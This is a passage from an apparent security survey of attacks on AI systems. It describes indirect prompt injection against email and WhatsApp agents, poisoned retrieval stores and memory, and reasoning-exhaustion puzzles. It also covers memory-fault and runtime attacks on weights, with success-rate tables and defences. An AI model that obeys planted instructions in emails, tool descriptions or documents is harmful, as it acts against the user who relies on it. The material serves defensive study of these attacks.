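The categories overlap. A jailbreak may work by overriding the system prompt, and a planted document may contain a jailbreak. But they need different defences. Jailbreaks get around safety training, for example by exploiting conflicts between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. An indirect injection may contain an instruction that no safety training covers, such as marking an email as read, which is harmful only because it did not come from the user.

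### From a planted email to a wrong action

Indirect injection is most dangerous for agents, which run a model in a loop. At each step, the model chooses a tool, such as a search engine or an email account, and the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. Every result from an outside source gives an attacker a chance to add text.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe an attack on an email assistant:

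1. The attacker sends an email that looks like marketing and contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The user asks the assistant to check for urgent messages.
3. The email tool returns the planted message together with the real ones.
4. The model follows the planted instructions. It marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.
5. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

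The attacker does not need access to the mailbox. The agent's log would show the wrong action, but such logs are often too long and complicated for users to check. Vassilev and colleagues describe other versions of the attack, in which an assistant forwards private emails to the attacker or sends the malicious message to everyone in the user's contacts. Planted text can also slow a model down or block its answers.

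*Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a working attack on WhatsApp users' assistants that the security firm Invariant Labs published in April 2025. The attack used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, in which each tool comes with a description that the model reads. The malicious tool was first described as supplying a random fact every day. Its description then changed to include instructions for using the genuine WhatsApp tool, and the assistant sent the user's message history to the attacker's number in what looked like a normal message. Asking for approval gave little protection, because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

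That was a researchers' demonstration, with no known victims, but criminals also appear to be interested. SmarterArticles cites a report by the security company Check Point, which detected about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March. They approached 1% of all the prompts it observed. These detections do not measure how many attacks worked. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way.

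### False documents in a retrieval store

An attacker can also change a model's answers without giving it any command. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application searches a store of documents for each question and gives the model the most relevant passages. A retriever converts the question Q and each text T into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are:

score(Q, T) = similarity( f(Q), g(T) )

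Here f and g are the networks that convert questions and texts. The application passes the k texts with the highest scores, often five, to the language model.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted false texts in such stores. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. Each planted text must meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval:** its score must be high enough to put it among the k texts that the model receives.
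- **Persuasion**, which the paper calls the generation condition: the model must give the false answer when it reads the text.

Each of the attacker's texts has two parts. The first is meant to get the text retrieved, and the second is a short passage, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself as the first part, since no other text resembles the question more closely. An attacker with white-box access to the retriever can adjust the wording of the first part to raise the text's retrieval score.

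The question and the false passage in each planted text both contribute to the attack's success. On questions about Wikipedia, the retriever selected texts containing only the question every time, but they produced the false answer 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false passage produced it 69% of the time, because the retriever selected about half of them.

The table shows results for the attacker who did not know the retriever, with five planted texts per question and 100 questions per store. For the last column, another model reworded each question before the search.

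| Store | Texts in store | Success, PaLM 2 | Success, GPT-4 | Success after rewording, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 97% | 97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 91% | 92% | 79% |

Five texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest store. The size of the store hardly matters, because the planted texts have to outweigh only the other texts that the model receives. When the system retrieved five texts per question (k = 5), almost all of them were planted. The attack still worked at least 94% of the time on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages. In a test of 1,000 other questions, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

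*PoisonedRAG* also tests three other defences:

- **Checking how predictable the text is.** This can expose strings of random characters, but a language model had written most of the planted text, so it looked normal.
- **Removing duplicates.** This had no effect, because the planted passages all differed.
- **Retrieving more texts.** With k = 50, at least 45 of the texts were genuine, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA.

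*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The result for k = 50 fits this, since many genuine texts on a subject do not answer the question. As with poisoned training data, obscure subjects are probably the easiest targets. But later attacks may need fewer planted texts. Vassilev and colleagues describe Phantom, which uses a single poisoned document.

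The PoisonedRAG experiments used models from 2023 and questions with short factual answers, so the success rates may not apply to current systems. The attack already succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

Defences against injected commands do little against false documents, because these documents contain no instruction to detect and the model is supposed to use the facts it retrieves. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes looking for signs of poisoning in the model's internal activations instead. Operators can also restrict who may add documents to the store. They can delete any false document they find, which they can't do with propaganda that a model absorbed in training.

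### Poisoned memory

Many assistants save notes about their users and load them into later conversations. A planted web page may get an assistant to save a false fact, such as a wrong account number, or a standing instruction. The attack can then continue after the user has closed the page. It may also be harder to recognise, because the note comes from the assistant's own records.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that one of their methods was poisoning the agents' memory. SmarterArticles reports that attackers already use a related method, planting malicious configuration files that agents load and trust in every session. These reports show that persistent attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed. An application can make such attacks easier to undo by recording where each note in the agent's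 memory came from and letting users review it.

### Defences that separate instructions from data

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. They give it examples in which instructions conflict, such as a web page that contradicts the user, and reward it for following the more trusted source. This reduces the number of successful attacks, but the model learns the ranking from examples, so unfamiliar wording can still defeat it.

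Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes, so thousands of collected examples could all be variants of one attack.

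A second model, used as a classifier, can check incoming text for instructions or check the agent's output, and block anything suspicious. Developers can add one without retraining the main model. However, Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can also fool the classifier, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate, much as such attacks had bypassed defences against adversarial examples.

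**System design.** Developers can instead assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. One such design works like this:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and decides which actions the task needs.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns the requested information, such as a date.
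3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and inserts that information where it belongs, without showing it to the planning model.

In the email example, the plan would be to fetch the messages and summarise them, and a planted sentence could not add a step that marks a message as read. The second model might still omit the deadline from its summary, although running it separately on each email would stop one message from affecting the others. The design does not prevent false information from reaching the answer, and it does not suit tasks in which the text has to determine the next action, such as handling whatever a customer's email requests.

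### Attack success rates in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues, most of whom work at the security firm Gray Swan, AI companies or government institutes, ran a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Participants could see how a model responded and adapt their next attempt.

Most of the other figures in the table come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last row is from *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that runs the same numbered attacks on many models.

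| Test | Model | Success rate | Did attackers adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of attempts | Yes |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% of attempts | Yes |
| Coding, 200 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | Yes |
| Graphical interface, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | Yes |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | Yes |
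| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% | Yes |
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0.41% | Yes |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Unclear |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Unclear |
| Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | Yes |
| *INFUSE* | Average of the models tested | 15.4% or 19.6%, depending on the scoring method | No |

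The competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, twice its official rate. However, participants knew the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which a real attacker seldom would. Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who reached 10,000 agents under those conditions could expect about 50 successes.

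Failure rates from different tests are hard to compare. Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of competition attempts, many of them by inexperienced attackers. Its failure rate was 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of attacks that had already worked on at least one model. In another Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks, the rate was 4.7%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Changes in the tests could also explain why Opus 4.8 did worse at coding than the older Opus 4.6.

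In the test with very strong attacks, more attempts also raised the success rate against Opus 4.5, from 4.7% for one attempt to 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Some scenarios therefore probably resist repeated attacks while others fail after a few attempts, as with the targets of data poisoning.

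Newer models resist injection better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists resistance to injection as the largest gain in its safety tests of agents. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as the company's most robust so far on an outside benchmark. But even if no attack succeeded in 129 browsing scenarios, and those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

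## Inputs that make a model slow, costly or unable to answer

An attacker can target the computing power a model uses instead of its answers. Two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation, and an attacker who finds inputs that need more can delay other users or increase the owner's bill. This is an availability attack, like poisoning that ruins accuracy on every input, but it requires no access to the training data or the weights.

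### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) named such inputs after sponges because they soak up energy. Two features of neural networks make these inputs possible.

A translation model does some computation for every token it reads or writes. It usually represents a common word as a single token but breaks an unfamiliar string into many. For example, the rare word "athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, and a single typing mistake raises that to seven. Odd text can also make the model write a very long translation.

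The other is the number of zeros among the values inside an image network. There are many, and some chips save energy by skipping them. An attacker can search for an image that produces fewer.

An attacker who knows nothing about the model can find sponge examples with a stopwatch:

1. Create a pool of random inputs.
2. Send each one to the model and measure the time or energy it takes.
3. Keep the most expensive tenth.
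4. Combine and alter these to make a new pool, then repeat.

On one translation model, the best sponge examples used 31 times as much energy as ordinary text of the same length. For short inputs to a simple language classifier, the increase was only about 11%. Image classifiers used only 1% to 3% more energy, because they do almost the same arithmetic for every image. Object detectors are more vulnerable because their computation grows with the number of possible objects they must sort through. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) cites an attack called Phantom Sponges that inflates this number.

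Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's online translator. Inputs of 50 characters raised its response time from about a millisecond to as much as six seconds, and some of the translations were thousands of characters long. This 6,000-fold increase is the best-known result in the field, but the service was tested several years ago. The researchers also assumed that the victim handled one input at a time and did not limit the number of requests.

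Later work pursued the same goal during training and against other kinds of network. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) corrupted training so that a model used more energy on every input. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends sponge examples to spiking networks, which save energy by computing with brief pulses.

### Networks that stop early

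Some image networks save time by stopping early on easy inputs. They have several exits, each with a small classifier. If the classifier at an exit is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, found that ordinary adversarial examples did not reliably slow multi-exit networks and sometimes made them faster. A network that is confidently wrong still stops early. Their attack, DeepSloth, changes the image so that every exit gives all the classes nearly equal probability. No exit is confident, so the image passes through the whole network.

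They measured how well a network used its exits on a scale from 0 (never stops early) to 1 (almost always stops at once). On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the score of a network based on VGG-16 from 0.77 to 0.01 and its accuracy from 88% to 13%. A variant of the attack lowered the score to 0.02 but kept accuracy at 81%. Under this variant, the system's owner would pay for the extra computing, while users would notice little more than the delay.

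The delay can be larger when a small device runs the first layers and sends difficult images to a remote server. In one such arrangement, the device normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the server, and the average response time was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack, it sent 96%, and the average response time rose to about 11 milliseconds. The attacker needed about two milliseconds to compute each altered image.

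These figures come from white-box attacks. When the attacker used a surrogate with a different design, the VGG-16 network's score fell only from 0.77 to 0.63. Adding the same pattern to every image lowered the scores of the networks tested by 3% to 21%.

Adversarial training gave partial protection. It raised the networks' scores under attack from 0.01 to about 0.32, but on unaltered images it lowered their scores from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61, and their accuracy from 89% to about 72%. A defender who trains this way loses much of the computational saving that the exits were meant to provide.

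### Why reasoning models widened the problem

In the worst case, an early-exit network runs all its layers once. A language model's worst case is much further from its average because it runs the whole network again for every token it generates, and it continues until it produces an end token or reaches a limit.

Early attacks on language models tried to keep that end token from appearing. Many produced nonsense strings, which filters catch easily, and some required access to the model's internal probabilities.

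Reasoning models gave attackers an easier route. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they write more steps when a problem seems hard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the average cost of a token. The attacker writes the input and so influences the middle term, which is often by far the largest. The formula understates the cost of very long responses, because each new token also has to take account of all the earlier ones. That part of the work roughly quadruples when the length of the response doubles.

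Many services charge a flat monthly fee and limit the number of messages. The provider then bears the cost of long responses, and a request that takes 20,000 tokens counts the same toward the limit as one that takes 1,000.

### Planted puzzles that leave the answer correct

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) showed in *OverThink* that the attacker need not be the user. They hid a puzzle in a document that an application retrieves to answer someone else's question, and used prompt injection to get the model to work on it. The model solved the puzzle in its reasoning, which many services don't show users, and then answered the user's question as usual.

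Puzzles that are easier for people can take a model more reasoning tokens than harder ones. Three models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 21,080 on Sudoku. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Sudoku takes so many tokens because it has many small steps that the model can check, so the model keeps finding mistakes and going back.

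They tested a general-purpose version of the attack on nine models. The table gives results for four of them on two sets of factual questions, FreshQA and SQuAD:

| Model and questions | Reasoning tokens, no attack | Reasoning tokens, attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 91% | 95% |
| o1, SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5, FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 | 84% | 80% |
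| GPT-5, SQuAD | 150 | 2,940 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7, FreshQA | 340 | 1,710 | 78% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7, SQuAD | 140 | 2,870 | 97% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1, FreshQA | 550 | 3,190 | 89% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1, SQuAD | 220 | 4,450 | 100% | 98% or more |

The largest increase in these tests, 46-fold for o1 on SQuAD, reflects how little reasoning those questions normally need. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on every set of questions, so the number of tokens depended on the puzzle and hardly at all on what the user had asked. Results varied more on long stories that require deduction, where the increase ranged from almost nothing to 12-fold and accuracy rose or fell by several points.

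Kumar and colleagues gave ChatGPT a document with a hidden puzzle. ChatGPT took 93 seconds to answer a simple question, compared with 11 seconds for the same document without the puzzle. This was a single demonstration, but it shows that a user may notice the delay even when the answer looks normal.

A planted puzzle could add more computation to an agent's task than to a chatbot's answer, because it stays in the agent's input. If it triggered new reasoning at each of 20 steps, the extra computation would be 20 times that for a single answer.

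### Short requests that look ordinary

An attacker who does have an account can directly send requests that take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. A model could take up to 191 seconds to answer a successful puzzle, so they trained a small network to predict the length of the response from an open model's internal activations. A prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds.

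They tested the puzzles on seven open models and three commercial ones, Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three versions of the attack had different limits on the length of the puzzle:

| Limit on puzzle length | Average input tokens | Average response tokens | Response tokens per input token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 60 | 17,096 | 287 |
| 256 tokens | 181 | 18,759 | 104 |
| 512 tokens | 375 | 17,570 | 47 |

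The paper's two main figures, about 18,800 tokens per response and 287-fold amplification, therefore belong to different versions. Response length also varied widely between models. With the 256-token limit, responses averaged 2,688 tokens for Kimi-K2, 6,783 for GPT-5 and 30,924 for MiniMax-M2. Kimi-K2 does not write out separate reasoning.

Much of this token use would occur with any hard question. The same ten models used an average of 11,926 tokens on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the trained attack made them use only 1.6 times as many.

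*NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that attackers often need no computed text. Plainly worded requests for impractical and pointless tasks made a wide range of open and commercial models produce excessive output.

Li and colleagues designed ThinkTrap for services that return only their responses. The attacker tries a prompt, counts the tokens in the response and uses the count to choose the next prompt. To keep the search manageable, the method changes only a small set of numbers and converts them into words. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes another black-box attack, which uses a genetic algorithm, the type of search that produced the first sponge examples.

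### How much computing time attackers can take

Suppose that a share m of all requests is malicious and that each malicious request costs r times as much as an ordinary one. Out of N requests, the malicious ones cost Nmr and the ordinary ones N(1 − m). The attackers' share of computing time is therefore

mr / (mr + 1 − m)

If 10% of requests are malicious and each costs 16 times as much as an ordinary one, attackers take 1.6/(1.6 + 0.9), or 64%.

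Liu and colleagues reported almost exactly this figure, 64.3%, from a simulation with 10% malicious requests, which implies r ≈ 16. But they also reported that their attack produces only six to seven times as many tokens as harmless queries. This ratio is lower because it compares the attack with the average of two sets of harmless questions, SimpleQA and SimpleBench, while the simulation used only SimpleQA, whose short factual questions need far fewer tokens.

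The choice matters a great deal. The next table applies the formula to the 18,759-token attack, using tokens as a stand-in for computing time:

| Ordinary requests | Average tokens | r | Attackers' share when m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 | 16.2 | 64% |
| Equal mix of SimpleQA and SimpleBench | 2,713 | 6.9 | 43% |
| Reasoning questions (SimpleBench) | 4,267 | 4.4 | 33% |
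| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11,926 | 1.6 | 15% |

A service whose customers mostly ask hard questions would lose a much smaller share of its capacity, because it already pays for long responses.

In the simulation, attackers also roughly halved the number of ordinary requests served per minute, from 8.52 to 4.28. If they took 64.3% of the computing time, the remaining 36% should have been enough for only about three ordinary requests per minute. The ordinary requests in the attacked run must therefore have been quicker on average, perhaps by chance in a sample of only about 100.

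#### Whether other users have to wait

An attack that uses up a provider's computing time does not necessarily delay its customers. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time, in order of arrival, so every long response delayed all the requests behind it. Modern servers use continuous batching, processing many requests together and admitting a new one as soon as another finishes. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that attacks based on long outputs are largely ineffective against such systems. The provider still pays for the extra tokens, but short requests no longer wait behind long ones.

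In ThinkTrap's tests, by contrast, five malicious requests per minute to a private server with 16 AI chips raised response times by up to 100 times and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. In extreme cases, the server ran out of resources and failed. Long responses occupy memory as well as computing time, so batching may stop helping once the memory is full.

Li and colleagues got long responses from commercial services, but they measured the collapse on their own machine. A large provider spreads requests over many more chips, so five requests per minute would hardly affect it. The danger is therefore greatest for organisations that run their own models on a few servers.

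### Documents that block an answer

A planted document can also stop a retrieval system from answering a particular question. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov demonstrated this in 2024 in *Machine Against the RAG*, and called the document a blocker. Like the false documents in PoisonedRAG, a blocker has to resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it. It then makes the model reply that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe, whereas the PoisonedRAG documents support a false answer.

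The attack exploits a model's tendency to decline when its sources are inadequate. Developers want this behaviour because it means the model makes fewer things up, and training it to answer regardless would bring those errors back. A company might use a blocker to hide a product recall, or an employee could use one to keep an old complaint out of search results.

Users have little reason to suspect an attack, since systems that aren't under attack also fail to find answers. An operator can look for blockers by removing one retrieved document at a time and asking again. If removing a document makes the answer appear, that document may be a blocker. With five retrieved documents, this test takes up to five extra runs for every refusal, and it can miss the attack if the attacker planted two blockers.

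### What the defences cost

**Token caps.** The surest way to limit the damage is to stop every response at a fixed length. Shumailov and colleagues proposed a similar rule for sponge examples, in which the owner measures the cost of natural inputs and cuts off anything far above it. Liu and colleagues tested four caps in their simulation, again with 10% malicious requests. The values of r below follow from the formula:

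| Cap on response | Attackers' share of computing time | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 3.4 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 6.8 |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 12.0 |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 16.2 |

A cap of 4,000 tokens more than halves the attackers' share, but it would cut off many legitimate requests. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 18,136 tokens on the AIME problems, so even the 16,000-token cap would interrupt many of its solutions. A user whose request reaches the cap while the model is still reasoning may pay for the tokens and receive no answer.

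**Token limits for each user.** Limiting the number of requests does little, since a single request can use so many tokens. A provider can limit tokens instead. A daily limit of 200,000 tokens would cover about 170 SimpleQA questions, 17 AIME problems or 11 of the 256-token attack puzzles. Users could still ask a few hard questions, but a mathematician working on AIME-level problems would reach the limit almost as fast as an attacker. Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts.

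**Pricing by use.** Charging per token makes an attacker who queries the model directly pay for the damage, but it also makes hard questions more expensive for everyone. At the average lengths above, an AIME problem would cost about ten times as much as a factual question. If the attacker plants a puzzle in a document instead, the application or customer that retrieves the document pays. A token budget has the same flaw, since an attacker could use up an innocent person's allowance.

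**Anomaly detection.** Filters catch nonsensical prompts but mostly miss well-formed puzzles. Liu and colleagues tested a combination of input and output checks on one open model. It caught every prompt from two older attacks but only 1.6% of the puzzles from their own attack, barely more than the 1.1% of AIME problems it flagged. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open guardrails, and none flagged their planted puzzles, because a Sudoku contains nothing harmful.

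A provider could watch accounts instead of single requests. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs bypass the early exits unusually often, and a provider could do the same for users whose questions always lead to long reasoning. This would also flag people who use a model mainly for difficult work, so temporarily slowing flagged accounts would be fairer than banning them.

**Cleaning retrieved text.** Kumar and colleagues had another model either filter or paraphrase the retrieved documents. Paraphrasing removed the extra reasoning caused by the general-purpose puzzles. Filtering did not, but it worked against puzzles written to fit the surrounding text. Both methods appeared to lower accuracy, since they can remove facts needed to answer the question. The size of that loss is uncertain because accuracy in this test was 60% without an attack and 100% with one, which suggests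 that chance strongly influenced the results.

**Limits on reasoning.** Some services let developers choose how much effort a model spends. Given the planted puzzle, o1 used 10,176 reasoning tokens at high effort and 4,940 at low effort. The lower setting cut token use by about half, but o1 still used 14 times as many tokens as it normally would at that setting. Lowering the effort also reduces the reasoning available for legitimate hard questions.

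Kumar and colleagues propose setting the limit from the user's question alone, before the model reads any untrusted text. A planted puzzle could then not raise the limit, although a user could still raise it by writing a question that takes a lot of computation to answer. The method would work well when the question's wording shows how hard it is, but would be less suitable when the difficulty lies in the document, as when someone uploads a long contract and asks only whether two of its clauses conflict.

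## Tampering with stored weights and the software that runs a model

An attacker who can access the memory that holds a model's weights, or the runtime (the software that executes the model's computations), can make the model fail on ordinary inputs. Adversarial examples, prompt injection and sponge examples, by contrast, leave the model unchanged.

### How one bit can ruin a model

Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign s, eight give the exponent e, and the other 23 give a fraction m between 0 and 1. The value is

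(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m)

For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, e is 126 and m is 0. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the first bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than a ten-millionth.

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number between -2 and 2, which includes almost all the weights in a typical network. Flipping that bit can therefore make nearly any weight enormous, and the weight's contribution then swamps everything else the next layer receives. In the common 16-bit format, the flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Many developers compress weights further, to 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, so one flip can change a weight by at most half the range of possible values.

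### Flipping bits through memory faults

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, cells in the next row can lose their charge and flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. To attack a model this way, the attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine and get the model's weights into a row with a cell that flips easily.

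Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, used Rowhammer against 8-bit models. Their attacker ran an ordinary program without administrator rights and knew the model's weights. Flipping 100 random bits in a small image network lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the attacker used gradients to find the most damaging bits among those that the memory could actually flip:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing | Bits flipped |
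|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 72.0% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.6% | 0.17% | 0.1% | 23 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 10.3% | 10% | 3 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 10.9% | 10% | 21 |

All 12 models in the study failed after 2 to 24 bit flips. The damaged models assigned almost every input to a single class, and the attacker could choose which one. With 18 flips, ResNet-20 put 99.6% of test images in the chosen class.

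Flipping the bits took less than ten minutes, but finding the weak cells beforehand took about five hours for each bank, or section, of memory. The test machine used DDR3, an older type of memory, and had about 600,000 weak cells. When Yao and colleagues let the attacker use only 0.1% of these cells, the attack did not reach its goal on two of four models.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. They found only eight bit flips in four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000, but a single flip in a 16-bit weight cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 80.26% to 0.02%.

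That figure is the worst result of 50 attempts, which took about half an hour. Each attempt moved the model in memory so that a different weight occupied the weak cell. Eight attempts were usually enough to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. Two other flips the researchers tested changed bits in the fraction and had almost no effect. None of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, but they expected a longer search to find one that did.

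The attacker needed only an ordinary user's rights but had to share the GPU with the victim. The attack also required error correction to be switched off and the victim to use a memory manager that immediately reassigns freed memory to the next program. Two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080, showed no bit flips.

### What error-correcting memory prevents

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, it can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error, and the hardware then changes the wrong bit and continues.

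Error-correcting code (ECC) stops the 2025 attack. It takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10% in Lin and colleagues' tests. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has since defeated it. With ECC off, the new attack produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in 2025, which is enough for two or three flips to fall in the same block.

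With ECC on, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. A detected error stops the GPU until someone resets it. They could cause about one detected error an hour, which would keep a cloud server out of service 22.7% of the time if each recovery took 0.3 hours.

They also gained full control of the host computer, after four days of preparation and an attack that took less than two minutes. The 2026 paper does not test model accuracy under ECC, but an attacker with full control can overwrite the weights directly. *GPUBreach* (2026) had already used memory faults to take over a host and alter code running on the GPU.

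NVIDIA's new security notice is dated 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. NVIDIA now advises operators to combine error correction (ECC) with an IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a network for sharing research computers. This combination blocks the takeover that relies on detected errors, but the one undetected error allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on.

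The danger is greatest on shared workstation GPUs. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips in the newer GPUs they tested or in those with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in many data centres. Giving each customer a whole GPU, or a separate partition of a GPU's memory, also stops one customer from flipping another's bits.

### A malicious runtime extension

An attacker who controls part of the runtime can tamper with a model without causing memory faults. Runtimes accept extensions from outside developers because no single company can support every kind of chip, and these extensions work directly on the model's numbers. Rahaman and colleagues built a malicious extension called AiSPY, which can strengthen backdoors, leak training settings, and carry out four attacks that need no trigger.

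The first reverses the signs of 25 weights. During training, the extension records which weights matter most, and it flips them once the model is in use. The table compares this with an earlier method that examines only the finished model:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | After AiSPY | After the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 57.5% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 5.5% | 28.5% |
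| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 89.0% | 0.5% | 50.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 90.1% | 20.9% | 76.4% |

The model became useless, but its accuracy of 0.5% is above the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, not below it, as the paper says. The starting accuracy of 89.0% is also surprisingly high, since ResNet-50 reached 80.26% in *GPUHammer* and only 69.6% in another of the AiSPY experiments. Differences in fine-tuning and test images may explain this.

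The second attack adds random noise to the gradients late in training, when the model has learned most of what it will learn and little training remains to repair the damage. It was meant to lower accuracy by one to three points. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points, but four of the nine losses were smaller than one point.

Some of these losses are hard to distinguish from chance, and each figure averages only three runs. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 scored 94.7% without the attack and 94.6% with it. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 lost 0.5 points, about as much as its accuracy varied between runs. The evidence of a loss is stronger for VGG-16, which lost 1.5 to 2.9 points.

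With the settings Rahaman and colleagues chose, their formula makes the noise at least ten times as large as the gradients' usual spread when the attack begins in eight of the nine cases. This suggests that the noise does not blend in with the normal variation in gradients, as they say it does. A developer would probably notice it by logging the size of the final weight updates, but would not notice it by watching only the accuracy.

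The third attack is the label rewriting mentioned earlier, which succeeded at least 96% of the time (the paper's text says 95%). Accuracy on other images fell by at most 0.7%. During the last two passes through the data, the extension replaces the label of every subgroup member it recognises, so the attack does not have to outweigh the subgroup's correct labels, as poisoning through data alone does.

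In the fourth attack, when a small detector flags an input from the chosen group, the extension raises the score of a wrong class before the runtime returns the answer. The attack doesn't change training or the weights. The paper reports success above 99% and collateral damage of at most 0.7%. Its results table shows success from 98.8% to 100%, with two of nine figures below 99%, and collateral damage of at most 0.6%.

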